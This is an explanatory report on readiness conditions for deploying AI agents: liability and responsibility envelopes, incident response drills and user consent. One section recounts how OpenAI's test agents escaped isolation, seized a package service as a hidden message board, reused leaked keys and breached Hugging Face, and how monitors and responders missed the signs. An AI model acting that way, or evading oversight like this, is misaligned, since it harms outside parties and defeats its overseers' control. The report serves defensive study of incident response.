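They hold the skill developer responsible for the bad queries, under standards and practice. They attribute the visits to Google to a platform operator who failed to restrict navigation, under regulation and professionalism. They hold the agent's developer responsible, under standards, for deploying the agent without compositional verification. The user's responsibility is negligible unless the user authorised the behaviour or knew of the risk, and institutions bear the remainder.

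Only the behaviours, risks and timings come from the data. Hu and colleagues made their own judgements that someone should have restricted the agent's searches, which parties should have done so, and which dimension each failure belongs to. It isn't obvious, for example, why unrestricted navigation should count as a failure of regulation and not of practice. They also put no numbers in the table, so the example doesn't produce a share for any party.

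They consider the objection that parties with different commercial interests and values will contest any division of responsibility. A deeper version is that no single set of weights could be legitimate for every community. They reply that disagreement about values is a reason to make the value choices explicit. Each field would set its own weights, which people could then see and dispute. On this view, the parties work out their norms through conflict over the weights, so such conflict does not show that the scheme has failed.

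This is a good reply to anyone who hoped for a neutral formula, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to deploy an agent next month. The readiness condition requires the weights before deployment, and Hu and colleagues offer no procedure for breaking a deadlock. A skill author who publishes on a public registry may never have heard of the company, and a model provider with thousands of customers will probably offer all of them the same terms. In practice, the party with the most bargaining power would set the weights.

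Hu and colleagues also leave open how weights should change as evidence of harm accumulates. A party that does not know its future weights can't easily insure against its share.

Parties in an open marketplace may not volunteer to test combinations of components, because everyone benefits from the testing but whoever does it bears the cost. Each party therefore does best by spending nothing on it, unless a regulator requires evidence of such testing for entry to the market.

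The obligations in an envelope are useful even without the weights. A company can settle who compares account numbers, who freezes payments, and who pays, up to what limit, if either fails. Companies routinely negotiate such terms.

### Other ways to draw the line

Hu and colleagues' formula applies after a harm. Other proposals focus on setting in advance what an agent may do. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that fit the task, rest on acceptable evidence, follow a permitted method and have the necessary authority. The agent acts alone inside the envelope and asks when it reaches the edge. Outside the envelope, it refers the matter to a person or does nothing.

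The purchasing agent might be allowed to pay an invoice if an employee uploaded it, the account is on today's approved list, the supplier lookup has run, and the amount is at most $5,000. The fraudulent invoice fails only the account check.

Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may allow someone to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both in the same workflow. Similarly, an agent that may add accounts to the approved list and pay any account on it can pay a fraudster without breaking either rule. A delegation envelope therefore needs rules about sequences of actions as well as single actions.

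They also suggest requiring more confidence for more severe actions. The agent would need higher confidence that all four requirements hold before sending $4,000 than before drafting an email. This helps only if the confidence estimate is reliable, and the fraudulent invoice looked convincing to the model.

A simpler scheme sorts actions into three tiers. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, distinguish actions that an agent may take alone, actions that it may only propose, and actions that it may never take. For the purchasing agent, the tiers might be:

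| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Reading invoices, looking up suppliers, paying listed accounts up to $5,000 |
| Advisory | Proposing a payment above $5,000 |
| Prohibited | Changing the approved list |

The tiers are one part of an "Agentic Delegation Policy". The rest covers the agent's purpose, memory, coordination with people and other agents, the checks on it, and how the policy carries over when the model or tools change. A policy must include conditions for stopping, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, because an agent without them may keep trying indefinitely. After a model upgrade, the deployer would retest whether the agent respects the boundaries between tiers, as well as whether its answers are accurate.

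Arora and two colleagues chose the word "policy" over "contract" because written requirements can't enforce obligations between organisations. The company could decide alone that its agent must never change the approved list, but it would still need the platform operator's promise to enforce this. A delegation policy and a responsibility envelope therefore complement each other. Neither proposal has much evidence yet. Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners but have not tested their policy on a working agent.

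The parties cannot transfer every responsibility by written agreement. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, distinguish where work happens from where someone has to answer for it. They predict that a company can buy a task as a component if it can check the output cheaply and a supplier can take responsibility for that output. If either condition fails, the evidence, review and final approval will tend to stay with the organisation that has to defend the result. For example, a lawyer remains responsible for a brief filed in court, even if a perfectly reliable service found the citations.

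One of their illustrations is close to the purchasing agent. A company can buy a risk score for a supplier because it can compare the score with the underlying data and the seller can guarantee a level of service. But named people and committees inside the company are responsible for approving the supplier. By this reasoning, the skill author's envelope should include a guarantee that lookups are accurate but no claim to approve suppliers.

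Hydari and Muzaffar also say that when a company hands over a task without its controls, rules that used to be part of an approval system end up in prompts, where they have no owner, version history or tests. They call the eventual cost of sorting this out "rule debt". An instruction such as "use your judgement on small invoices" is a payment policy, and the company's envelope should name the person responsible for it. Their propositions are untested, and they offer the cases only as illustrations.

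Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the conclusion that differs most from the others. Burgess argues from promise theory, which describes systems as collections of independent actors, human or artificial, that make promises about their own behaviour. Its basic rule is that no actor can make a promise on another's behalf.

In its envelope, each party should promise only what it controls. The platform operator can promise that its payment tool will reject unlisted accounts. It should not promise that the model will never accept a fraudulent invoice, because it does not control the model.

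Burgess then argues that responsibility lies mostly downstream, since whoever receives an output decides whether to rely on it. The agent is responsible for acting on the model's reply, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. By this argument, the company bears nearly all the responsibility for the fraud. The skill author would bear none, despite having the highest κ in the example, because the skill worked as advertised.

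But a company can make this choice only if it can tell a good output from a bad one. The invoice reader returned a correct account number, and its output showed no sign of a problem. The downstream rule works much better if suppliers have disclosed their components' limits, which is one of the main reasons to have envelopes. Burgess does accept that serious bugs remain the provider's responsibility and that evidence of negligence could shift the blame.

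### What does the law require?

European law has no general requirement for responsibility envelopes. The closest equivalent is Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. The provider of such a system and any company that supplies tools, services or components for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

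The agreement does not have to specify who may stop the agent or who pays for a loss. Article 25 is delayed along with the other high-risk duties, and it probably would not cover the purchasing agent anyway.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the presumption of fault in the EU's AI Liability Directive can't apply when harm comes from components interacting in a way that no single party designed. That directive never became law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw it because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). It published the notice on 6 October 2025, seven months before Hu and colleagues' paper appeared.

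The error makes their legal discussion out of date but does not weaken their case for better records. Liability for AI now depends mainly on national law. In Malta, for instance, Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that a claimant must prove both the malfunction and who is responsible for it, which requires "complex case-by-case analysis". Good records would make that analysis easier.

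The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a product launched on 9 December is covered. The Official Journal originally printed 9 December, and many guides still give that date, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May.

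Liability under the Directive is strict. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that only natural persons may claim. The company that lost $4,000 to the fraudster could not claim, both because it is not a natural person and because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses.

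It could help a consumer whose household agent uses a faulty file-sorting skill and destroys family photographs. The consumer could claim against the agent's manufacturer and, if the skill is a defective component, against the skill's manufacturer too. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* adds that providers of related services and businesses that substantially modify a product may also be liable.

When several parties are liable for the same damage, the Directive lets the claimant recover the full amount from any one of them. A ratio of 5:4 would matter only when the party that paid sought a contribution from the other. The parties also can't use a contract between themselves to escape liability to the person harmed. This is the opposite of Burgess's approach, because the claim goes to the manufacturers no matter how freely the consumer chose the product.

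Several other provisions bear on agents made of many components:

- **Combinations.** The test for a defect now takes account of risks from connecting products to each other and of a product's ability to keep learning, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).
- **Free skills.** The Directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product may still be liable. A platform operator that bundles a hobbyist's skill could therefore be liable for its defects.
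- **Attackers.** A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a hacker exploited the weakness in its product.
- **Updates.** An update after the starting date may bring an older product under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns.
- **Evidence.** A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. Claims can arise for up to ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear.

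The rule on evidence gives suppliers a strong reason to keep the records they promise in their envelopes. A skill author who deletes test results after a year may have nothing to disclose if someone brings a claim in the fifth year.

Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide for Irish life-science companies, advises them to settle who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance, and who decides when to act. It also recommends that contracts with developers support this division of responsibility and provide access to the information needed to investigate a problem. These terms would cover much of a responsibility envelope, and other industries could use them just as easily.

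The Directive depends on national legislation, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In June, Jones Day counted ten countries with draft laws, while only Hungary had adopted one. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. In the UK, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI as products, but it doesn't expect to produce its final report until late 2027.

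For a commercial loss like the fraud, the company would have to rely mainly on its contracts and ordinary national law. Suppliers' standard terms may give it very little protection. The MIT licence, common for open-source code, provides software "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for its use. If the invoice-reading skill came with that licence, the promises in the skill author's draft envelope would go far beyond what the author had legally agreed to.

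A deployer can't expect to pass the blame to the software itself. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The case concerned a small claim and a chatbot that only answered questions, so it doesn't settle how courts will divide responsibility among an agent's suppliers.

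The company should therefore make the envelopes part of its supply contracts instead of filing them as technical documents. Many commercial contracts state that they replace all earlier promises between the parties. Under such a contract, the platform operator's separate promise to freeze payments within 15 minutes might not be enforceable.

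## What does it take to exercise an incident response plan for agents?

The fourth readiness condition, a rehearsed incident response plan, is meant to reveal problems before a real emergency. The platform operator has promised to freeze payments within 15 minutes, for example, but nobody knows whether it can until someone phones and asks for a freeze. The number on file may belong to an employee who left last year, or the freeze may stop new payments but let queued ones through. Hu and colleagues don't specify who should take part in the rehearsal, how realistic it must be, or what would count as failing it.

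### What responders have to do

The current US guidance is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced a handbook from 2012. In the handbook, a separate team ran a cycle of four phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. Incidents were rare then, and most were over within a day or two. NIST now describes them as frequent and says that recovery often takes weeks or months, so organisations should share lessons during an incident instead of waiting until it is over.

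The new guidance has three functions for preparation (govern, identify and protect) and three for the response itself (detect, respond and recover). For the purchasing agent, detecting means noticing a suspicious payment and deciding whether it is an incident. Responding means stopping further payments, finding and removing the cause, and telling the people affected. Recovering means restoring the agent, checking that it works and declaring the incident over.

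Deciding whether something is an incident can be hard. NIST's definition covers events that threaten information systems "without lawful authority" and violations of law or policy. In the invoice fraud, the fraudster broke the law, but the agent used a valid login to make a payment it was allowed to make. A security team looking for intruders might see nothing wrong. The company therefore needs its own criteria, such as counting as an incident any payment to an account the supplier disowns.

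Agents also complicate most of the steps that follow. Several copies may be running at once, some started by employees and some by a schedule, so if only the one that made the bad payment is stopped, the others could still make another. Cancelling their shared login would stop all of them from making payments, but also from reading invoices. An agent that can create accounts or copy passwords may also have given itself another way to get access.

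Restarting the agent does not remove what it has written to memory. After the fraud, memory may list the fraudster's account as the supplier's usual one, and the agent will rely on that in its next run. A backup is safe only if it predates the false note, and NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. Deleting the note also destroys evidence of how the agent was misled, so responders should copy the memory first. They should also record their own actions so that an investigator can distinguish the agent's changes from theirs.

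A bank may be able to recall a payment, but some actions cannot be undone, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger.

Communication involves more parties than usual. NIST distinguishes between coordinating the people who have work to do, notifying those affected, speaking to the public, and voluntarily sharing information that might help others. If a faulty skill caused the loss, its author may have hundreds of other customers using it, and they will hear about the fault only if someone tells the author.

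### Discussions, drills and live tests

NIST gives a high priority to finding improvements through tests and exercises, including those held with suppliers. For instructions, it refers readers to the *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), which distinguishes between training people, exercising plans and testing systems. The guide also describes two kinds of exercise, tabletop and functional. *What is a cyber exercise*, a course page from the Finnish university JAMK, defines a tabletop exercise as one where people sit together and discuss what they would do in a scenario, without touching any equipment, and a functional exercise as one where they carry out their duties.

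| Form | What people do | A weakness it could reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through the invoice fraud | Two managers each think the other has authority to freeze payments | Whether the freeze works |
| Functional exercise | Respond to the fraud with the agent connected to a simulated bank | The operator's on-call staff cannot find the company's account | Faults that exist only in the real payment system |
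| Live test | Freeze the real payment tool while a small test payment is waiting | The waiting payment goes through anyway | Whether anyone would have noticed the fraud |

A tabletop exercise takes little effort and would probably satisfy the wording of the readiness condition. But it is weak evidence of readiness for an agent that can spend money, because a participant can say "we would freeze the payments" and nobody checks whether they can. A sensible company would start with a tabletop exercise, fix the confusion it reveals, and then run a functional exercise, which is a live test that can be short and needs only two or three people.

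The 2006 guide covers events for a single organisation and excludes large ones that involve several, so it is a poor fit for an agent whose parts come from different companies. NIST's 2025 guidance recommends including relevant suppliers in planning and response. It also recommends that contracts define what a service provider may do on its own authority, such as switching off a service to contain an incident. The company should therefore ask the platform operator to send its real on-call staff, because an exercise in which a company employee plays their part can't show whether they would answer a call.

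### An exercise for the purchasing agent

The following functional exercise lasts about two hours. All its details are invented.

A fraudster posing as a supplier has written to the company to announce a new bank account. An employee has added the account to the approved list without phoning the supplier, so the platform operator's check will let payments through. Four copies of the agent are running, all connected to a simulated bank. Participants know that an exercise will take place that week, but not when it starts or what it is about.

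The head of accounts leads the response. The other participants are an employee who uses the agent, the company's IT administrator, a lawyer, the platform operator's on-call staff, and a contact at the skill author. A facilitator plays the supplier and the bank, and an observer records the time of every decision.

| Time | Event | What a good response includes |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent pays $4,000 to the false account, and the facilitator says nothing | A monitor or employee notices |
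| 0:20 | The agent pays another $600 and $400 to the same account | The same |
| 0:30 | The supplier phones to ask where its $4,000 is | The employee reports the call, and the head of accounts declares an incident |
| 0:35 | The platform operator's usual contact does not answer | The company tries a second contact or cancels the shared login |
| 0:50 | A scheduled task starts a fifth copy of the agent | The administrator finds it and confirms that it cannot pay anyone |
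| 1:00 | Memory describes the false account as the usual one | The administrator copies the memory, then removes the note |
| 1:15 | The bank recovers the two smaller payments but not the first | The head of accounts records the $4,000 as lost |
| 1:30 | Another supplier asks whether its account has changed too | Staff check the whole approved list |
| 1:45 | A manager wants the agent running again by the evening | A named person decides, after a test with a false invoice |

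If the participants act early enough to prevent a later event, the facilitator skips it. A company that plans to use a commercial language model to read the logs should also test this during the exercise, because the model's safeguards may stop it from analysing malicious text.

The company should settle its measures and pass marks beforehand:

- **Time to detect** runs from the first false payment to the declaration of an incident. If nobody notices before the supplier phones, it is at least 30 minutes.
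- **Time to stop** runs from the declaration until no copy of the agent can pay. The observer separately times the platform operator's 15-minute promise, which starts with the company's request.
- **Share of actions reversed** needs two figures. The bank recovered two of the three payments (67%) but only $1,000 of the $5,000 (20%).
- **Completeness of the evidence** is the share of payments that an outsider can reconstruct from the saved records.

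One successful exercise is little evidence of reliability. An operator that met its deadline in all of ten independent rehearsals might still miss it about a quarter of the time (the upper limit at 95% confidence is 26%). An exercise is mainly useful for revealing particular faults, such as a dead phone number, which the company can then fix.

*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025), a paper about a training game, lists common weaknesses of tabletop exercises, most of which also apply to functional ones. Scripts are predictable, participants have to play several roles at once, and few organisations turn the lessons into lasting changes. Exercises also tend to leave out how legal, executive and technical staff depend on each other, and they take a lot of organising. The purchasing exercise avoids some of this by having people do their own jobs and hiding the start from them. Afterwards, the company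 should assign each fault to a named person with a deadline, then repeat the part that failed. A second exercise would work better with a different fraud, since people will remember the script.

### How OpenAI responded to its own agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident produced an unusually detailed record of people trying to detect and stop a large group of agents. It can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents do such things, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

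Most of that record comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published an analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period starts after two of the main warnings and ends six days before the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. The account of OpenAI's response therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself, although OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

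| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitor reports suspicious network activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of Artifactory, the service that supplies their software packages. They take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
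| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitor reports unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident |

The monitors detected trouble two weeks before the breach, and on 27 June staff worked out that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The response failed first in deciding what to do next, and then in passing on what staff knew. OpenAI reports that when it repaired Artifactory in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a compromised service, rebuilt it, and let the tests resume.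 By 8 July, agents had a new message board on the rebuilt service.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security analysts at IANS emphasized the failure of incident response. This is a fair reading of the weeks before the breach, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

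One reason for the hesitation may be that the agents did not look like attackers. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was looking for answers to its test. OpenAI now says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A plan that requires responders to judge an agent's intentions will slow them down, and those intentions made no difference to the harm Hugging Face suffered.

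Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it moved quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Finding every copy of the models took much longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family, but they found another little-used version and stopped it only on 29 July, nine days after containment began.

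The agents had also left keys and code in a readable part of Artifactory. On 19 July, the day before containment began, agents running on a different model found them and used them to regain administrator access. The agents that built the second message board may also have learned the trick in training, since OpenAI trained them while the first board existed. OpenAI doesn't claim that they did. Deleting files would not remove something a model had learned, so responders need to know which models were trained on data from the incident.

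OpenAI handled the evidence better. On 5 July, staff preserved the contents of the compromised service before rebuilding it. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys in files they had saved from an outside account that the agents used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation and had seen the same account. These matches established the connection a day after the alert.

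Both companies then published a lot about the incident. Willison (2026), a software developer, described Hugging Face's late-July technical timeline as extremely detailed. OpenAI later added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. In the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such corrections are not a sign of failure as long as they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew and when. Dating corrections is a good rule for anyone drafting announcements in an exercise, where the first version of events is usually wrong.

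Would exercises have exposed these weaknesses?

| Weakness | Exercise that would probably have exposed it |
|---|---|
| Staff understood the alert of 27 June but let the test continue | A tabletop exercise that presents the same alert and asks who may stop a test, and on what grounds |
| Leaders did not learn about the message board | A functional exercise in which one shift hands an open case to the next, and an observer checks what the leaders know |
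| Staff overlooked one version of the model for nine days | A live test in which staff stop every copy of a harmless model, then compare the result with an independent list |
| Staff did not find the stolen keys in Artifactory before other agents used them | A live test in which somebody leaves marked, harmless keys in a readable folder and times how long staff take to find them |
| OpenAI took four days to connect the public announcement with its own agents | A joint exercise in which another company reports an attack and each participant has to check whether it is the source |

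In May, few people would have written a scenario in which agents leave each other notes in a software store. The first two exercises do not require that foresight, because any scenario in which staff find an agent breaking its limits would have raised the question of who may stop the test. An exercise is less likely to have revealed the agents' second message board, which they hid in the names of folders, and finding it would have required better monitoring.

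OpenAI has since made pausing the default. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour, and severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and on rules about who can isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Under the new default, staff would have been expected to pause the test of 27 June, because they had confirmed that the alert was real.

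OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim. A page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and the staff on call in June did not stop it.

### Can software carry out the response?

The slowest steps in that incident were human ones, so there is an obvious case for automation. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, present a system that detects an incident, repairs the damage and writes a rule to prevent a repetition, all while the agent is running. (This is a different Xiao from the one who worked on ContrAgent.)

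Each AIR rule has three parts, which a developer writes in ordinary language. The trigger specifies which tool activates the rule, the check describes what counts as an incident, and the remedy sets out how the agent should respond. In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a file of system accounts into an unprotected folder. The agent then checks the folder, recognises the incident, deletes the copy, looks for other exposed files and ends the task. Afterwards, AIR has the agent write a second rule that blocks any future plan to copy system files into such folders.

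Xiao and two colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent. One wrote and ran code, one handled objects in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks and counted only those that led to an actual incident. Adding up their results by category gives these totals:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective prevention rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
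| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 (22%) | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The paper's summary gives success rates above 90% for all three stages. For repairs by the code agent, the rate is that high only if one excludes the 445 incidents in categories the paper marks as irreversible, such as deleting a sensitive file or posting one online. AIR repaired all of the other 122. A deployer who wants to know how much harm will remain should count the irreversible incidents too, just as the company should include the lost $4,000 in its exercise.

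Some of the detection figures are also hard to interpret. AIR detected only 19 of 30 incidents in which the agent left out a default case in its code. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent often didn't produce the fault, but by their own definition a task without a fault should not have counted as an incident, so either AIR missed 11 faults or the incident count is wrong.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, which puts the true false-alarm rate below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. But the agents failed 32 of those tasks for other reasons, and the code agent wasn't tested for false alarms. The checks made safe tasks take 40 to 44% longer.

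The written remedies seem to help. When the researchers removed them and had the agent work out its own repair, success fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. (These rates differ slightly from those in the table, and the browser rate counts only detected incidents.) This supports writing playbooks in advance, at least for language models. The prevention rules also worked well when agents repeated the same tasks. Over three rounds, incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the code agent and from 67 to 5 to 2 in the simulated home. But the rules came from those same tasks, so the decline does not show how well they would prevent an unfamiliar incident.

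Speed is the best reason to use AIR. On average, it took between 17 and 38 seconds to recognise an incident and carry out the remedy. No person on call could match that, so a company should probably automate the first freeze on payments.

For the purchasing agent, however, AIR would begin its check only after the payment tool had finished, when the money might already be gone. It also relies on the agent to judge its own actions, and a model fooled by a fraudulent invoice will probably see nothing wrong with the resulting payment. People who had read descriptions of each danger beforehand wrote the rules in the main experiment. Rules written by GPT-5 were less reliable. They detected 85% of the code agent's incidents, and some prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check model-written rules and that uncertain cases go to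 a person.

Those people then need practice. An automatic system can freeze payments in seconds, but someone has to decide whether to leave hundreds of suppliers unpaid over a weekend, what to tell them, and when to restart the agent. NIST recommends that incident handlers be able to choose and perform containment actions by hand, even where software can also do so. Automation makes this skill harder to maintain, because people who rarely intervene will forget how. A test showing that AIR works therefore cannot replace the exercise that the readiness condition requires. It would be more useful to switch off the automatic freeze halfway through an exercise and check whether anyone notices.

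### Do exercises improve the response?

People recommend exercises much more confidently than the evidence supports. In its note on exercises, NIST says only that they may provide helpful information and prepare staff, and it cites no measured effect.

Anwar and Liu tested their training game with four graduate students. In the game, a player works with teammates played by language models to uncover four hidden stages of an attack, and dice rolls decide whether each step succeeds. The students said they were more likely to use it than the card game it is based on, but the quiz meant to measure their knowledge was too easy to show much improvement. Each student also played alone, so the study did not test whether the game helps teams coordinate. With four participants and no real incident, the study is at most evidence that students like the format.

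Governments have started to hold exercises on AI incidents too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a tabletop exercise with AI companies in June 2024 and another that September. It used the exercises to develop a playbook for sharing information, which it published in January 2025. The playbook is useful, but it does not show that the participants would handle an incident better than companies that did not take part.

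A convincing study of whether rehearsal helps would randomly assign teams to rehearse a plan or only read it. A month later, both groups would face an unfamiliar scenario, and the researchers would compare how long each group took to stop the agent and how many of the agent's actions each group reversed. There is no known study of this kind for agents.

Experience from other fields probably carries over in part. In any emergency, people need to know whom to phone, who may shut a system down and how to hand over a case, and these are the steps that went wrong at OpenAI before the breach. Technical practice will transfer less well, because an agent may have a new model and three new skills by the next incident, while a fire drill prepares people for a building that stays the same. Companies that rehearse may also be better run in general, so their better results would not prove that the rehearsals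 helped.

Practice may achieve little without follow-up. When OpenAI's staff responded to a real compromise on 5 July, they took the service offline the same day and preserved the evidence, but the agents were back on the internet within three days.

The main argument for the readiness condition is therefore that a tabletop exercise takes only an afternoon, and finding one dead phone number before an incident could make it worthwhile. That is reason enough for a company whose agent handles money, but it would not justify an elaborate annual drill for an agent that only sorts photographs.

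### Who has to be told, and by when?

An exercise should include the legal deadlines, because several of them are short.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation that controls the personal data, to its data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, where feasible |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system, to a national authority | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, and 2 after serious disruption to critical infrastructure |
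| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |

California also requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73 will have little effect until the delayed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The data protection rule already applies to ordinary companies, but exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk.

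If the invoice fraud leaked no personal data, the company could lose $4,000 and have no duty to report it under any of these rules. Its plan should still state when to tell the supplier whose name the fraudster used, because the fraudster may be writing to that supplier's other customers.

The European deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, which can be hard to identify. At OpenAI, some staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing a service, but the leaders responsible did not yet know what that meant. In an exercise, the observer should record both when the first employee had enough information to recognise a breach and when the head of accounts declared one. If the two times are a day apart, the company has used a third of its 72 hours by the time of the declaration.

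Australia was not notified until 10 September 2026 that AI agents had gained access to its Medicare portal in June, at least ten weeks earlier. If nobody had recognised the access until September, the weakness was in monitoring, and a notification exercise would not have helped. If people knew about the access but had not settled who should contact a foreign government, a tabletop exercise would probably have exposed the gap within an hour.

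## How can a deployer show that users gave informed consent?

The fifth readiness condition requires a consent procedure that the deployer has tested on users, because a click on "I agree" does not show that a user understood what they were agreeing to. The click also may not record the right kind of consent, since people use "consent" to mean several different acts.

### Terms, standing permissions and single approvals

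| What the employee does | Example | What this settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to terms | Accepts a page about the agent on the first day | Whether the employee will use the agent | Whether any particular payment is right |
| Grants a standing permission | "Pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 without asking me" | A whole class of future payments | Which invoices will turn out to belong to that class |
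| Approves a single action | "Pay $4,000 to this account?" | That payment | Every later payment |

A record of one kind of consent is not evidence of another. An employee who has approved fifty payments one at a time has not agreed that the agent may make the next one without approval. Someone who accepted terms stating that the agent "may make payments" has not judged any particular payment. Standing permissions require the most judgment because users have to decide about cases they have not seen.

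### What informed consent requires

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that research ethics usually describes informed consent in terms of information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers who study consent in software add that people must be able to reverse it. So somebody has to disclose the facts that matter, and the user has to understand them, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw later, all of which are harder to achieve with an agent.

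Disclosure is difficult because nobody has a list of what the agent will do. A phone app can declare at installation which data it needs, but *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent often can determine which data it needs only during a run. The company can still disclose the possible kinds of consequences and the limits that software enforces, such as the $5,000 ceiling.

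Users are less likely to understand what they are agreeing to when a request names a tool but not its effect. An employee who sees "Allow the supplier-lookup skill?" cannot tell which parts of an invoice will leave the company. Employees may not be consenting freely if their employer has told the accounts department to use the agent and has removed the old payment form. Withdrawing consent affects only future actions. Cancelling a permission at noon does not reverse a payment made ten minutes earlier or erase what the agent has already written to memory.

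The agent also affects people who never see a consent screen. An invoice may name the clerk who handles the supplier's accounts, and a colleague's email may end up in the agent's memory. The employee who uses the agent can't consent for them. The company has to protect these people by limiting what the agent does with their information and, where the law requires it, by telling them.

### Do people understand what they accept?

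Ma and colleagues tested whether a click shows understanding. They asked 293 American parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app (not an agent) and to decide whether to allow it. Each parent scrolled through the same privacy policy, about 1,000 words long, in one of six randomly assigned designs. The parents then answered six questions without looking back at the policy, and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

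| Design | Median time on the policy | Passed at first attempt | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 8 seconds | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, with simple explanations | 39 seconds | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Highlighted, in six sections with a minimum time on each | 55 seconds | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| The same sections, with simple explanations | 51 seconds | 14.5% | 43.6% |
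| Plain text, then timed slides repeating the key terms | 70 seconds | 41.7% | 31.2% |

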